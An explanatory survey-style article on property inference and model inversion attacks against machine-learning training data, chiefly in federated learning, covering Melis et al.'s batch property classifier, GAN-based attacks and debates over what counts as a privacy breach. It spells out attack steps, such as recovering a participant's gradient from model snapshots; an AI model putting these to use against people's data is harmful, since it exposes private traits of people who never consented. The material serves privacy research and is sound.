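# Inferring Properties of Some of a Participant's Training Data from a Machine Learning Model

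## What it means to infer a property of some of the training data

Property inference is a privacy attack on a machine-learning model's training data. An outsider studies the finished model, or the messages that several parties exchange while training one together, and works out facts about the data that are unrelated to the model's task. This joint training is called collaborative learning, and its best-known form is federated learning. For example, several hospitals or many phone owners can build one model while each keeps its own records on its own machines. This is a large part of the appeal, but the messages still depend on the records.

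*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018; presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019) distinguishes two kinds of disclosure. In the first, a face recogniser has a class for each person, including a man called Bob, and somebody with access to the model may be able to find out that Bob wears glasses. This describes the class "Bob", and a model that recognises him well can hardly avoid learning it. In the second, a model is trained only to tell men from women, and its training data includes Bob's photo album. The adversary, meaning the party that does the spying, learns that Alice is in some of the photos, or that some of the people in them wear glasses. Neither fact describes men or women in general. Melis and colleagues see "no legitimate reason" for a model to reveal such things and attribute the leak to the way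 models learn.

Both examples involve glasses, but they differ in the main task, which is whatever the model learns to predict. For the face recogniser, "wears glasses" is a class-wide feature, typical of all members of a class. For the gender classifier, it is a subset property, true of some training inputs but not of their class as a whole.

### Training a model together

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photo, and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, the weights, written θ. During training a second function, the loss L(x, y; θ), measures how badly the model does on an input x whose correct label is y. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Training moves all the weights a small step the other way, over and over. Working through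 the entire training set for each step would take too long, so the computer takes a small group of inputs, a batch b, averages the loss over it and applies

θ ← θ − η ∇L(b; θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In most of the face experiments by Melis and colleagues a batch held 32 photos.

The gradient depends on the photos as well as their labels. For a simple layer of a neural network, it is the product of the error passed back from the layer above and the numbers that represent the input at that layer. If those numbers happen to differ between photos with and without glasses, the gradient can differ too, whatever the model's task.

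Several parties can share the work. In the simpler scheme each participant downloads the current model, computes the gradient g on one batch of its own data and sends it to a server, which adds up what it receives and takes the step:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η Σₖ gₖ

Every participant then downloads θₜ. A participant who keeps the last two versions of the model can take the difference and subtract their own contribution. With two participants, this leaves the other's gradient on a single batch. With ten, it leaves the sum of nine gradients, and a trace of Alice in one of them has to be detectable despite the other eight.

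Model averaging reveals less. Each participant takes many steps on its own, going through its whole dataset, and submits the resulting weights. The server passes on only the average, with each participant k weighted by its number of training inputs nₖ out of a total of n:

θₜ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) θₜ,ₖ

A fellow participant now sees the combined effect of all participants' training on their data. The survey *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this FedAvg and treats it as the standard form of federated learning with a central server. In either scheme, the change in weights that a participant contributes is called an update.

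Researchers usually judge an attack on such updates by having the adversary score each case and then computing the AUC. This is the chance that a random positive case, such as an update from photos with glasses, scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *SoK*, a "systematization of knowledge" about privacy attacks, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out that plain accuracy can mislead. If nine photos in ten show no glasses, an adversary who always answers "no glasses" is right 90 per cent of the time and has learned nothing. Salem and colleagues therefore measure the adversary's advantage over a baseline as (s − G)/(1 − G), where s is the adversary's success rate and G is the success rate of a baseline that ignores the model. In this example G is 0.9, so an adversary who is right 95 per cent of the time has an advantage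 of 0.5.

### Four things an adversary may learn

Suppose that Bob and one other participant train the gender classifier together. Bob is the target participant, the one under attack, and the other is the adversary, who might have any of four goals.

The adversary may want to know what a class looks like, for instance which features the model has learned as typical of photos labeled "woman". Techniques such as model inversion and the generation of artificial faces try to recover these features. They describe women in general, and Bob's album is only one of the sources the model learned them from.

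In membership inference, the adversary already has an exact record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. For example, the adversary might have a photo of Alice on the beach and want to know whether that exact photo is in Bob's album. The adversary already knows what the photo shows, but may not know that it is in the album. In other settings, learning that a record was in the training data can itself do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on people with a certain disease, then learning that a man's record was used reveals his diagnosis.

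A subset property is a yes-or-no fact, such as "Alice is in the photo" or "somebody in the photo wears glasses", that is true of only some photos in the album. The adversary doesn't need any of Bob's photos to look for it, but does need auxiliary data, meaning their own examples with and without the property. These are easy to get for glasses, but to look for Alice the adversary must have other pictures of her.

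Last, an adversary can infer the property ratio, which is the share of the whole training set that has the property. For example, 30 per cent of the photos might show people with glasses. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes an adversary who works out the gender ratio in a training set from a model that classifies race.

The definition of a subset property can be made exact. Write P(x) = 1 if input x has the property and 0 if not, and let

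p(y) = Pr[P(x) = 1 | x belongs to class y]

Let p(y) be the probability that an input in class y has property P, taken over the whole class regardless of who holds each input. If p(y) is 1, P is a property of the class itself. If 0 < p(y) < 1, P is a subset property within the class. A single participant may still hold only inputs that have a subset property. For example, all the reviews that one party contributes to a sentiment classifier might come from the same writer. Authorship by that writer is then a property of the party's entire dataset, but not of the class "positive review".

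In the strongest case, p(y) is the same for every class, so P is statistically independent of the label. Knowing that a photo shows a woman then doesn't help in guessing whether she wears glasses. Melis and colleagues concentrate on properties of this kind, though some of their examples are closer to independent than others. They write that wearing glasses has no correlation with gender, but in their face dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, they report a correlation of 0.157 between gender and eyeglasses (zero would mean independence) and −0.025 between gender and sunglasses.

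A correlation of 0.157 between gender and eyeglasses is negligible for a single photo but not for a batch. Assume for simplicity that half of all photos show men and half show glasses. Then one gender makes up about 58 per cent of the people with glasses and 42 per cent of those without. An adversary who saw only the gender labels of two batches of 32 photos, one in which everybody wears glasses and one in which nobody does, could guess that the batch with more of that gender was the one with glasses. This guess would be right about nine times in ten, which is an AUC of roughly 0.9. With the correlation for sunglasses, the same guess gives an AUC of about 0.58. Much of the success of an attack that finds eyeglasses in such batches may therefore come from gender, while an attack that finds sunglasses almost every time must be using other information.

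Inferring a subset property is easy to confuse with attribute inference and subject-level inference. In attribute inference, as NIST's glossary defines it, the attacker already has partial knowledge of one record and infers a sensitive attribute of it, for example Alice's diagnosis from her age and postcode. Property inference does not start from a particular record. In subject-level inference, the attacker knows only what a person's data are generally like and tries to determine whether any of that person's data were used in training. Inferring that "Alice is in some of Bob's photos" comes very close to this. Salem and colleagues formally class subject-level inference with inference about distributions, since the attacker must distinguish a mixture of data with Alice from one without her, but they add that in spirit it is a question about membership.

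The property may also attach to a longer or shorter stretch of the training. Melis and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- A property of one batch. They count a batch as having the property if at least one input in it does, and the adversary tries to tell such batches from the rest.
- A property of a participant's whole dataset, such as the authorship of all its texts. Here the adversary can average the scores of many batches.
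- A property of a period of training. When people keep adding new data, the adversary can look for the moment at which the property appears or disappears.

The last of these can be the most revealing, because a date links the training to outside events. For example, a stranger's face might begin to appear in a participant's updates just after that participant uploads photos from a trip. Melis and colleagues trained a model to detect young adults in photos. The target's data included batches in which all the people were of the same gender, but only between steps 500 and 1,500 of 2,500. The adversary's scores clearly rose and fell with these batches. Model averaging makes it much harder to infer properties of single batches, because each update covers a participant's entire dataset.

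### Two meanings of "property inference"

The term has changed in meaning since 2018. De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, uses it as he and his co-authors did in the paper on Bob and Alice, to mean that the adversary infers something true of a subset of the training inputs but not of their class. The only such attack he knew of was the one from 2018, and he left open whether such attacks were possible outside collaborative learning.

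Five years later, the American standards institute NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that defines the term differently. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that property inference, "also called distribution inference", aims to learn global information about the training data, such as the fraction of the training set that has some sensitive attribute. This definition does not involve classes or the contrast between one participant's data and everyone else's. They nevertheless list federated learning among the settings where researchers have demonstrated the attack, so the taxonomy puts both meanings under one heading.

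The second name, distribution inference, comes from *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021), which proposed a single game to replace several informal notions of property inference. A trainer secretly picks one of two versions of a data distribution, such as company emails of which either 80 or 50 per cent have a negative tone. The trainer draws a training set from that version and uses it to build a spam filter. The adversary receives the filter and has to guess which version the trainer picked. The adversary learns a fact about the source of the data, and no single email matters much.

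The two meanings overlap in one case. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual attack as a test between two fractions, t₀ and a larger t₁. If t₀ is zero, the attack tests whether the property occurs in the training data at all, which the paper calls property existence. "Is Alice in any of the photos?" is a question of this form. But in the 2018 setting the adversary asks it about one participant, and often about one batch, while the test between fractions usually concerns the complete training set of a finished model.

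Both usages are still current. The survey by Li and colleagues illustrates property inference with the example of inferring eyeglasses from a model that classifies gender or race. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) uses the term more loosely, for inferring demographic information and other sensitive characteristics of a client's private data. In split learning, a client and a server train a model jointly, each running some of its layers. *QuanText* (2026) reserves the term for aggregate properties, such as demographic proportions, and explicitly contrasts these with attributes of individual records.

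Claims about risk depend on which meaning is used. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that property inference poses no significant threat to privacy, since a general property of a dataset can hardly expose any specific person in it. This is mostly right for ratios in a large pooled dataset. He makes an exception for federated learning where a participant's data concern only one or a few people, such as a phone full of its owner's health measurements. Bob's album is close to that exception. The argument about large datasets also offers no reassurance to Alice, who never joined the training and may not know that it took place.

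### When a disclosure counts as a breach

Any useful model reveals something about its training data, so learning something new from it is not enough to count as a breach. Melis and colleagues require, at a minimum, that the adversary learn more about the training inputs than about other members of the same classes. Inferring from the face recogniser that Bob wears glasses does not meet this requirement, because it is equally true of photos of Bob that weren't used for training. Inferring from the gender classifier that Alice is in Bob's album does, because that fact doesn't apply to other photos of women.

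The reasoning behind the test is older than machine learning. An ideal named after the statistician Tore Dalenius holds that a data release should teach nobody anything new about any individual. De Cristofaro notes that no useful model can achieve this. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, written during a dispute over the privacy protection of the 2020 US census, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) explain why nobody should want to achieve it. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer, even if the studies ended before he was born. To call this a violation of his privacy, they write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) similarly objects that methods comparing an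 attacker's knowledge before and after a release count general knowledge as harm.

Han and Wang dispute this in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, where they hold that accurate reasoning from other people's records to one person's can disclose private information about that person. Mr S might agree with them when his insurer raises the premium. Salem and colleagues say it is "up to debate" whether a loss of privacy for the wider population counts as a privacy risk, and that a model's owner has to decide which group to protect. Both sides have a point because they are addressing different questions. The test of Melis and colleagues isolates the added risk to a person from having their data in the training set, but it is a poor guide to whether somebody should build the model at all.

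The test also sets only a minimum standard, because it does not measure harm, which depends on the property inferred. An adversary who discovers that one of Bob's batches contained sunglasses passes as clearly as one who discovers that Bob has begun to see a cancer specialist.

The test is less clear for property ratios. If 30 per cent of the training photos show glasses and so do 30 per cent of photos in general, an adversary who learns the figure has learned about the population. If the two percentages differ, the adversary has learned something about that particular dataset. Suri and Evans concede that attacks of this kind are hard to distinguish from the ordinary purpose of machine learning, which is to capture the statistics of a distribution.

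The face recogniser is the hardest case for the test, though the test seems to settle it most easily. The class "Bob" contains only one person, so a fact about the class is a fact about him. Melis and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether a good classifier could hide such facts, or whether it should. This is convincing as an account of what the recogniser needs in order to work, but Bob may still object to strangers learning his appearance from a published model. The fact that he wears glasses in all his photos, not just the ones used in training, does not answer that objection.

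## What a model reveals about a whole class

A face recogniser with a class for Bob has to store some description of Bob's face in its weights. Someone who has the model but none of the photos can turn part of that description back into a picture. This technique is called model inversion, and Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) applied it to faces in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*.

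### Drawing a face from a recogniser

Fredrikson and colleagues were studying companies that sell access to trained models over the web. Besides a label, these services often return a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each class. Write f(x) for the confidence that photo x shows Bob. Training adjusts the weights and leaves the photos alone, and the attack does the reverse:

1. Start with an image x₀ in which every pixel is zero.
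2. Compute the cost c(x) = 1 − f(x) and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the cost: xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ − λ∇c(xᵢ₋₁), with λ = 0.1.
4. Repeat until a hundred steps bring no improvement, or for at most 5,000 steps.

"Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures" tested face reconstruction on the AT&T face database, which has ten greyscale photos of each of 40 people. Each of three models trained on seven photos per person. Mechanical Turk workers then saw each reconstruction beside five real faces and had to pick the matching person or answer that none matched. When the right person was among the five, workers identified them up to 87 per cent of the time from the simplest model's reconstructions, against just under 20 per cent for guessing. The two deeper models recognised faces more accurately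 but gave blurrier reconstructions. An adversary who could only send queries would have to estimate the gradient pixel by pixel, which would take 50 to 80 days per face for the deeper models.

The photos of the right person shown to the workers came from the three that Fredrikson and colleagues had kept out of training. The experiment therefore measured whether a reconstruction looks like Bob, not whether it looks more like Bob's training photos than like other photos of him. By the standard of Melis and colleagues, only a closer resemblance to the training photos would count as a breach.

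Another attack in the same paper does meet that standard. It targeted decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys. A decision tree sorts cases by a chain of simple questions, and the published trees included the number of training respondents on each path. The adversary knew a respondent's other answers and used these counts to infer whether the person had admitted to cheating on a partner. The attack never wrongly identified anyone in the training data as having admitted it, but it found only about a fifth of those who had. It was much less precise for people outside the training data. This is attribute inference, but it is also called model inversion, which causes some confusion. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists the 2015 paper among attacks that recover individual samples, which fits the attack on the survey trees but hardly fits the one on faces.

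### A generator trained against the shared model

Model inversion works on a finished model. In collaborative learning, a participant can also watch the model change during training and influence those changes. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) used this to build an attack in *Deep Models Under the GAN*.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from real images. The discriminator's output shows how to adjust the generator so that its next images are more likely to be classified as real. Training a GAN ordinarily requires a collection of real images. Hitaj and colleagues noticed that an adversary in collaborative learning doesn't need one, because the target participant keeps training the shared model on real images and the shared model can serve as the discriminator.

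Suppose the target holds images of classes a and b, while the adversary holds class b and has declared another class, c. The adversary wants to know what class a looks like.

1. Both train honestly until the shared model reaches a set accuracy.
2. The target downloads the model, trains it on real images of a and b, and uploads the changes.
3. The adversary downloads the result and adjusts the generator until the model classifies its images as a.
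4. The adversary labels these images c, adds them to their own training data, trains and uploads.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The false label in step 4 makes this an active attack. After the adversary's upload, the shared model tends to classify anything resembling a as c. When the target next trains on real images of a, the loss is high, and training reduces it by learning what distinguishes the real images from the imitations. Those details enter the shared weights, and the adversary can use them to improve the generator.

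The first experiments used MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The target held the digits 0 to 4, and the adversary held 5 to 9 plus an extra class for the fakes. The generator produced recognisable digits from the target's half, even when the participants exchanged only a tenth of the model's parameters. The digits were visibly sharper with the false label than without it. Hitaj and colleagues then used the AT&T face photos, first with two participants who each held photos of 20 people. In a second setup with 41 participants, 40 each held photos of one person and the adversary held none. The adversary still obtained a recognisable face of the person on the target's device. Adding noise to the updates stopped the attack only when there was too much noise for the model to learn.

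Hitaj and colleagues judged these results by eye. For the digits, they printed each generated image below the training image closest to it. They did not check whether digits from outside the training set were equally close to the generated images.

### The case against calling it a breach

Melis and colleagues base their objection largely on that missing comparison, writing that there is no evidence that such a generator can even distinguish a training input from a random member of the same class. A trained classifier contains the features typical of each class, so an adversary can use it to produce new examples of the class. If all members look alike, the new examples resemble the training images and every other member equally well. For example, one handwritten 9 looks much like another, and all photos in the class "Bob" show Bob. The 2017 attack was demonstrated on two datasets, MNIST and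 the AT&T faces, and in both the members of a class look alike.

Melis and colleagues ran a GAN attack on a gender classifier trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild, targeting the class "female". The attack produced a generic female face, and nobody could tell from it whether a photo of any particular woman had been in the training data.

They also object to the set-up. The false label works by fitting the model's picture of a class closely to one participant's data, so that participant must hold everything in the class. Melis and colleagues knew of no deployment where this is so. I would not lean heavily on this point,

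 though, because such a deployment is easy to imagine: a model that recognises phone owners by their faces, with one class per owner.

The attack's practical weakness under model averaging is better documented. In *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2018) reran the 2017 attack on the AT&T faces with 20 participants and model averaging. The generator did not converge, because averaging dilutes the adversary's input, and the shared model's accuracy fell and fluctuated so much that honest participants might well have noticed. Hitaj and colleagues had expected their attack to work equally well against federated learning.

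### When a class-wide feature is still sensitive

The two sides of the dispute partly agree. Hitaj and colleagues call the leak an intrinsic property of machine learning. They write that either the model learns successfully or the data stay private, and "we cannot have it both ways". They also concede that their attack is sometimes harmless. If the target's device holds ordinary medical records, the generator produces ordinary invented records, and the adversary may learn nothing of interest.

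They argue that what generated examples reveal depends on the context. If the device holds only the records of cancer patients, the generated patients will all have cancer. In another example, a class with the meaningless name "jj3h221f" contains about 6,000 pictures of horses. The adversary can learn from the generated pictures that the class holds animals, probably horses. Generated speech is unintelligible, but it may reveal the speaker's language or sex. If Alice wears glasses or has brown hair, a generated image of her will show it.

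They also argue that when one company trains a model on pooled data, only the company can misuse the data, whereas in collaborative learning any participant can spy on any other. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, does not prevent this because the adversary needs only the shared model.

The cancer and horse examples work because one participant is the only source of the class, so a feature of the class is also a fact about that participant's data. This suggests asking what would change if a person or a participant had stayed out of the training altogether. Melis and colleagues compare one training photo of Bob with other photos of Bob and find no difference. But if Bob had stayed out, there would be no class "Bob", and the model would reveal nothing about his face. By contrast, leaving one woman among thousands out of the gender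 classifier's training data would not change the generic female face.

On this view, a class-wide feature is sensitive when the class's data comes from one or a few people, or from a single participant whom the adversary can identify. It is much less sensitive when the class is large and drawn from many sources, though harm is still possible. De Cristofaro gives the example of a model that reveals a strong correlation between people's visible traits and their genetic predisposition to a disease. Anyone who knows of the correlation can then infer something about a stranger's genome by looking at them. No individual could have prevented this by withholding their data, and it may be impossible to prevent without making the model useless.

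### Aiming at one participant

Wang and colleagues wanted to recover what distinguishes one participant's data from everyone else's, even when several participants hold the same classes. Their adversary is the server, which in plain federated learning receives each participant's update separately.

The server first looks for artificial images that would have produced the update it received from participant k:

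X_k = argmin ‖u_k − u(X)‖ + λ·TV(X)

Here u_k is the real update, u(X) is the update that images X would cause, and TV(X) penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The server then trains a GAN whose discriminator has the structure of the shared model but three outputs, which indicate whether an image is real, which class it belongs to, and whether it comes from the target or from somebody else. The artificial images serve as examples for the third output. For the first output, the server needs its own real images, such as the test set it uses to evaluate the model.

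In the digit experiment, each of ten participants held images from three random classes, and the target's digits were rotated. The generator produced rotated digits. The face experiment also had ten participants. The target's photos showed two people wearing glasses, while other participants had photos of the same people without glasses. The generator reproduced the two people with glasses and distorted the faces of people who were not in the target's photos.

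The classes in the face experiment are people, so "wears glasses" is a subset property, and the attack recovered it for one participant. The evidence is thin because Wang and colleagues introduced the difference themselves and showed only a few images. They also reported an inception score, a common measure of the quality of generated images, but images from their active variant scored higher (1.61) than the real photos (1.55), so the score evidently does not measure likeness to the target.

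*Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* (2020) describes a way to read class-wide features from a single participant's update without a generator. In the last layer of a classifier, each class has its own row of weights. The gradient for that row is proportional to the representation of the inputs, meaning the numbers the layer below outputs for them. Rows for classes that the participant holds have conspicuously large gradients, so an adversary can see which classes are present, read off a representation for each, and then work backwards through the fully connected layers. With two classes of 20 samples on each device, the inferred representations had a correlation of up to 0.99 with the real ones. Such uneven data are common in federated learning and make the leak worse because few classes mix in the same update.

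### Sharper pictures, doubtful likenesses

Later inversion attacks on face recognisers mostly search among realistic faces. The adversary trains a generator G on public photos and searches for the input z at which the recogniser is most confident that G(z) shows Bob. The result looks like a face even when the recogniser is a deep network of the kind on which the 2015 method failed. The attacks also need less access to the model than they used to. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, used only the predicted label. According to *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025), attacks that use generators can get better results from a model's outputs alone than comparable attacks with full access.

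Papers on these attacks have reported success rates above 90 per cent, but Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that many of the successes do not show the right person. The usual test passes the reconstruction to a second classifier trained on the same private photos and counts a success if it returns the right name. When Ho and colleagues ran this test on reconstructions that did not look like the target, between 74 and 98 per cent passed, depending on the attack and the classifier. Fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary photos of strangers passed when assigned random names. The search had found images that trigger the classifier's response to Bob without resembling him, and a similar classifier responds in the same way. An adversary with no photo of Bob cannot easily tell these images from accurate ones.

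Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ten attacks in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* and found that none reproduced the training set exactly. The best three all used generators and worked at the level of the class. Wen and colleagues measured coverage, the share of training photos that are the closest match to at least one reconstruction. For one of the three attacks, coverage fell from 100 per cent with 1,000 training photos to about 19 per cent with 20,000. The smallest set seems to have held one photo of each person, which would make recovering the class nearly the same as recovering the photo. With more photos per person, the attack recovers the person's general appearance but leaves most individual photos unmatched, as Melis and colleagues would expect.

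One result from Wen and colleagues fits less neatly with the view that inversion only reveals what a classifier needs to learn for its task. They compared reconstructions from a model pre-trained on other data and then trained on the target photos with reconstructions from a model trained on the target photos alone. GPT-4o judged the pre-trained model's reconstruction closer to the original for 989 of 1,000 photos. Wen and colleagues attribute this to features beyond those the model needs to generalise. The pre-trained model was also more accurate, so some of the extra features must have helped with the main task. When they narrowed the model's last inner layer from 2,048 numbers to 128, leaving less room for such features, the reconstructions became worse.

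## Race and glasses in a gender classifier's training photos

Model inversion and generators produce a picture of a class. An adversary who wants to know whether a particular batch contained photos of people with glasses needs only a yes or no. An ordinary classifier can provide that answer if it is first trained on gradients for which the answer is known. In collaborative learning, the adversary can compute as many of these gradients as they want, because every participant has a copy of the shared model.

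### The batch property classifier

Suppose Bob and the adversary are the only participants, and each sends the server one gradient per step. The adversary's auxiliary data are face photos with and without glasses, from the same classes as Bob's photos. The attack by Melis and colleagues runs during training.

1. In step t, the adversary saves the snapshot θₜ₋₁ of the shared model, computes a gradient g_adv on a batch of their own training data and sends it to the server, as any honest participant would.
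2. Using the same snapshot, the adversary computes one gradient on a batch of auxiliary photos with glasses and another on a batch without, and keeps both, labelled. Nothing from this step leaves the adversary's machine.
3. After enough steps, the adversary shrinks every labelled gradient by max pooling, which cuts the long list of numbers into short, non-overlapping stretches and keeps only the largest number in each.
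4. The adversary trains a random forest of 50 decision trees on the shrunken gradients. This forest is the batch property classifier.
5. For any step, the adversary recovers Bob's gradient as (θₜ₋₁ − θₜ)/η − g_adv, shrinks it in the same way and passes it to the forest, which returns a score between 0 and 1.
6. To judge Bob's whole dataset rather than one batch, the adversary averages the scores over all steps.

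This is passive inference, since the server receives nothing unusual. In the active variant, the adversary also shapes their own updates so that the shared model better separates data with the property from data without it. The passive adversary needs gender labels too, or has to let the model guess them, because the loss in step 2 depends on each person's correct gender. Melis and colleagues, however, list labels for the main task as a requirement of the active variant only. Labeling face photos by gender takes little work.

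Melis and colleagues also tried logistic regression and gradient boosting, but the random forest did best. Training the attack took less than a minute on average and needed no graphics processor. Attacks on finished models take far more computation. The usual method, as Domingo-Ferrer describes it, is to train many imitation models, some on data with the property and some on data without, and then train another classifier on their weights. In collaborative learning, each pass through the shared model yields a labelled example.

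Max pooling is needed because the gradient is large. The face model in this experiment had three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, with roughly a million weights, most of them between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Pooling loses some information. For example, it keeps only 0.02 from the three entries 0.02, −0.9 and 0.01.

Averaging the scores, as in step 6, is a cautious way to combine them. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning*, used Bayes' rule instead. If g₁ to g_R are the gradients observed in R steps and a is the property, then

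log P(a | g₁, …, g_R) ≈ Σᵢ log P(a | gᵢ) − (R − 1) log P(a) + C

where C does not depend on a. Take ten scores of 0.6, and assume that the property was as likely as not beforehand. Their average is still 0.6, but the formula multiplies the odds of 1.5 to 1 ten times over, giving about 58 to 1, or 98 per cent. This relies on the gradients being independent once the property is fixed, which holds only roughly. In the experiments by Li and colleagues the same private batch produced every gradient. The errors of the classifiers also pile up in the sum. With only 100 auxiliary records, an adversary who saw ten rounds did no better than one who saw five.

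### Why the gradient depends on the glasses

Let h be the representation that a layer receives and W the layer's weights, so that the layer outputs Wh. During training, the layer above passes back an error δ for each output, which measures how the loss would change if that output rose slightly. For one photo, the gradient of the weight from input unit j to output unit i is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ hⱼ

and for a batch it is the average of these products over the photos. The error depends on the main task. The other factor, hⱼ, is whatever the model registers about the photo at that point, whether or not it has anything to do with gender.

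For example, a weight might take its input from a unit that is 1 when the person wears glasses and 0 otherwise. For a batch of four photos, the errors passed back might be 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2.

| Photos with glasses | Gradient of the weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| First and second | (0.4 − 0.1)/4 = 0.075 |
| Second, third and fourth | (−0.1 + 0.3 − 0.2)/4 = 0 |

If nobody in the batch wears glasses, every product is zero, and so is the gradient. If the first two people wear glasses, the gradient is 0.075, and an adversary who sees it knows that somebody wore glasses. This inference can fail, as in the last row, where three of the four people wear glasses but their errors cancel, so the gradient is zero, the same as for a batch with no glasses.

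This is one reason to look at many weights together. The glasses unit also feeds other units in the next layer, and each of those receives its own errors. Suppose the errors for a second output unit are 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The last three people wear glasses, so the gradient of the second weight is (−0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2)/4 = −0.1. The glasses therefore leave a trace in the second weight even though they left none in the first. They would be completely hidden only if the errors canceled for every output unit.

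A trained network rarely has a unit that is exactly 1 for glasses and 0 otherwise. More likely, many units respond somewhat more strongly to dark outlines around the eyes, but also respond to eyebrows and shadows. The gradients from batches with and without glasses therefore overlap, and the random forest has to learn from examples where they usually differ.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and the gradient of each filter weight likewise adds up the products of error and input over all positions. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) pointed out in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that one cannot simply read the inputs of such a layer off its gradient, because there are far more inputs than weights. In the face model, each photo consists of 8,742 numbers, while the filters of the first layer have only 864 weights, not counting biases. One therefore cannot solve for the photo directly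 from that layer's gradient, but a random forest needs much less information to choose between two answers.

The formula also implies that the traces should shrink as the model gets better at its main task, because its errors shrink. Li and colleagues did find that attacks on a single round became weaker as training went on.

### Results on Labeled Faces in the Wild

For their main test, Melis and colleagues used Labeled Faces in the Wild, which has 13,233 small colour photos (62 by 47 pixels) of 5,749 people, labelled for gender, race, age, hair colour and eyewear. They split the photos evenly between the target participant and the adversary, with each property equally common in both halves. Each batch held 32 photos. Half of the target's batches contained only photos with the property the adversary was trying to infer, and the other half contained none. The attack gave these results when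 gender was the main task.

| Property | Correlation with gender | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Race "black" | −0.005 | 1.0 |
| Race "Asian" | −0.018 | 0.93 |
| Sunglasses | −0.025 | 1.0 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.157 | 0.94 |

The correlations for race "black" and sunglasses are close to zero, so the gender labels can explain almost nothing of the two perfect scores.

The result for eyeglasses is harder to interpret, because the gender labels alone would allow an AUC of about 0.9. When the model learned to recognise smiles instead, the correlation with eyeglasses weakened to −0.083. By the same estimate, the labels alone would then give an AUC of about 0.75, yet the attack reached 0.97. If the attack had relied mainly on the labels, it should have done worse with smiles than with gender, but it did slightly better.

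The main tasks also included age, race, hair colour and eyewear, making sixteen pairings of main task and property in all. No AUC was below 0.91. The AUC depended more on the property than on the main task. Race "black" and sunglasses gave 1.0 with all four main tasks tried for each, while "Asian" ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 and eyeglasses from 0.94 to 0.97. Brightness may explain the difference, since skin tone and dark lenses change the brightness of a large part of a closely cropped face, while thin frames change only a few pixels. Melis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

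Melis and colleagues recorded the model's representation of each photo at four points, after each of the three convolutional stages and at the fully connected stage near the output. They then plotted the representations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together. The points clustered by race in the plots for the three convolutional stages, with photos labelled "black" apart from the rest, and by gender in the plot for the fully connected stage. They concluded that the convolutional layers had learned to separate photos by properties unrelated to the main task, in addition to what the task required.

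The plots fit the gradient argument, since the representation differs by race and is one of the gradient's two factors. They are weaker evidence that the model learned to separate race, because a first layer with arbitrary filters would also respond differently to lighter and darker images. It makes no difference to the adversary whether the model learned a feature or the feature was already present in the pixels, as long as the gradient depends on it.

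### What the test made easy

In this experiment, either every photo in a batch had the property or none did, although Melis and colleagues count a batch as positive if even one photo has it. Real albums are seldom divided this way. If one photo in ten shows glasses and batches of 32 form at random, about 3 per cent of the batches contain no glasses, nearly all the others contain a few, and a batch full of glasses practically never occurs. The adversary would have to distinguish a batch with three pairs of glasses from one with none or six. The table of results does not show how well the attack does this, though Melis and colleagues did vary the share of positive photos when they looked for a particular person.

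Uniform batches occur when every photo in a participant's dataset has the property, for instance when an optician contributes photos of customers wearing glasses. Li and colleagues say this is common in distributed learning, where data differ between participants but are similar within each participant's dataset.

Half of the target's batches were positive, which also makes the attack look more useful than it would if positive batches were rare, although the AUC does not depend on how common they are. An adversary with an AUC of 0.94 might catch eight in ten positive batches while raising a false alarm on one in ten of the others. When half of the batches are positive, most alarms are right. If only 10 batches in 1,000 are positive, the same adversary gets 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. For this reason Li and colleagues also report the share of positive cases that an attack catches when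 false alarms are limited to 1 per cent of the negatives. When they inferred patients' gender from gradients of a model trained on medical claims, the AUC was 0.81 but this share was only 16 per cent. The perfect scores for race "black" and sunglasses do not have this problem.

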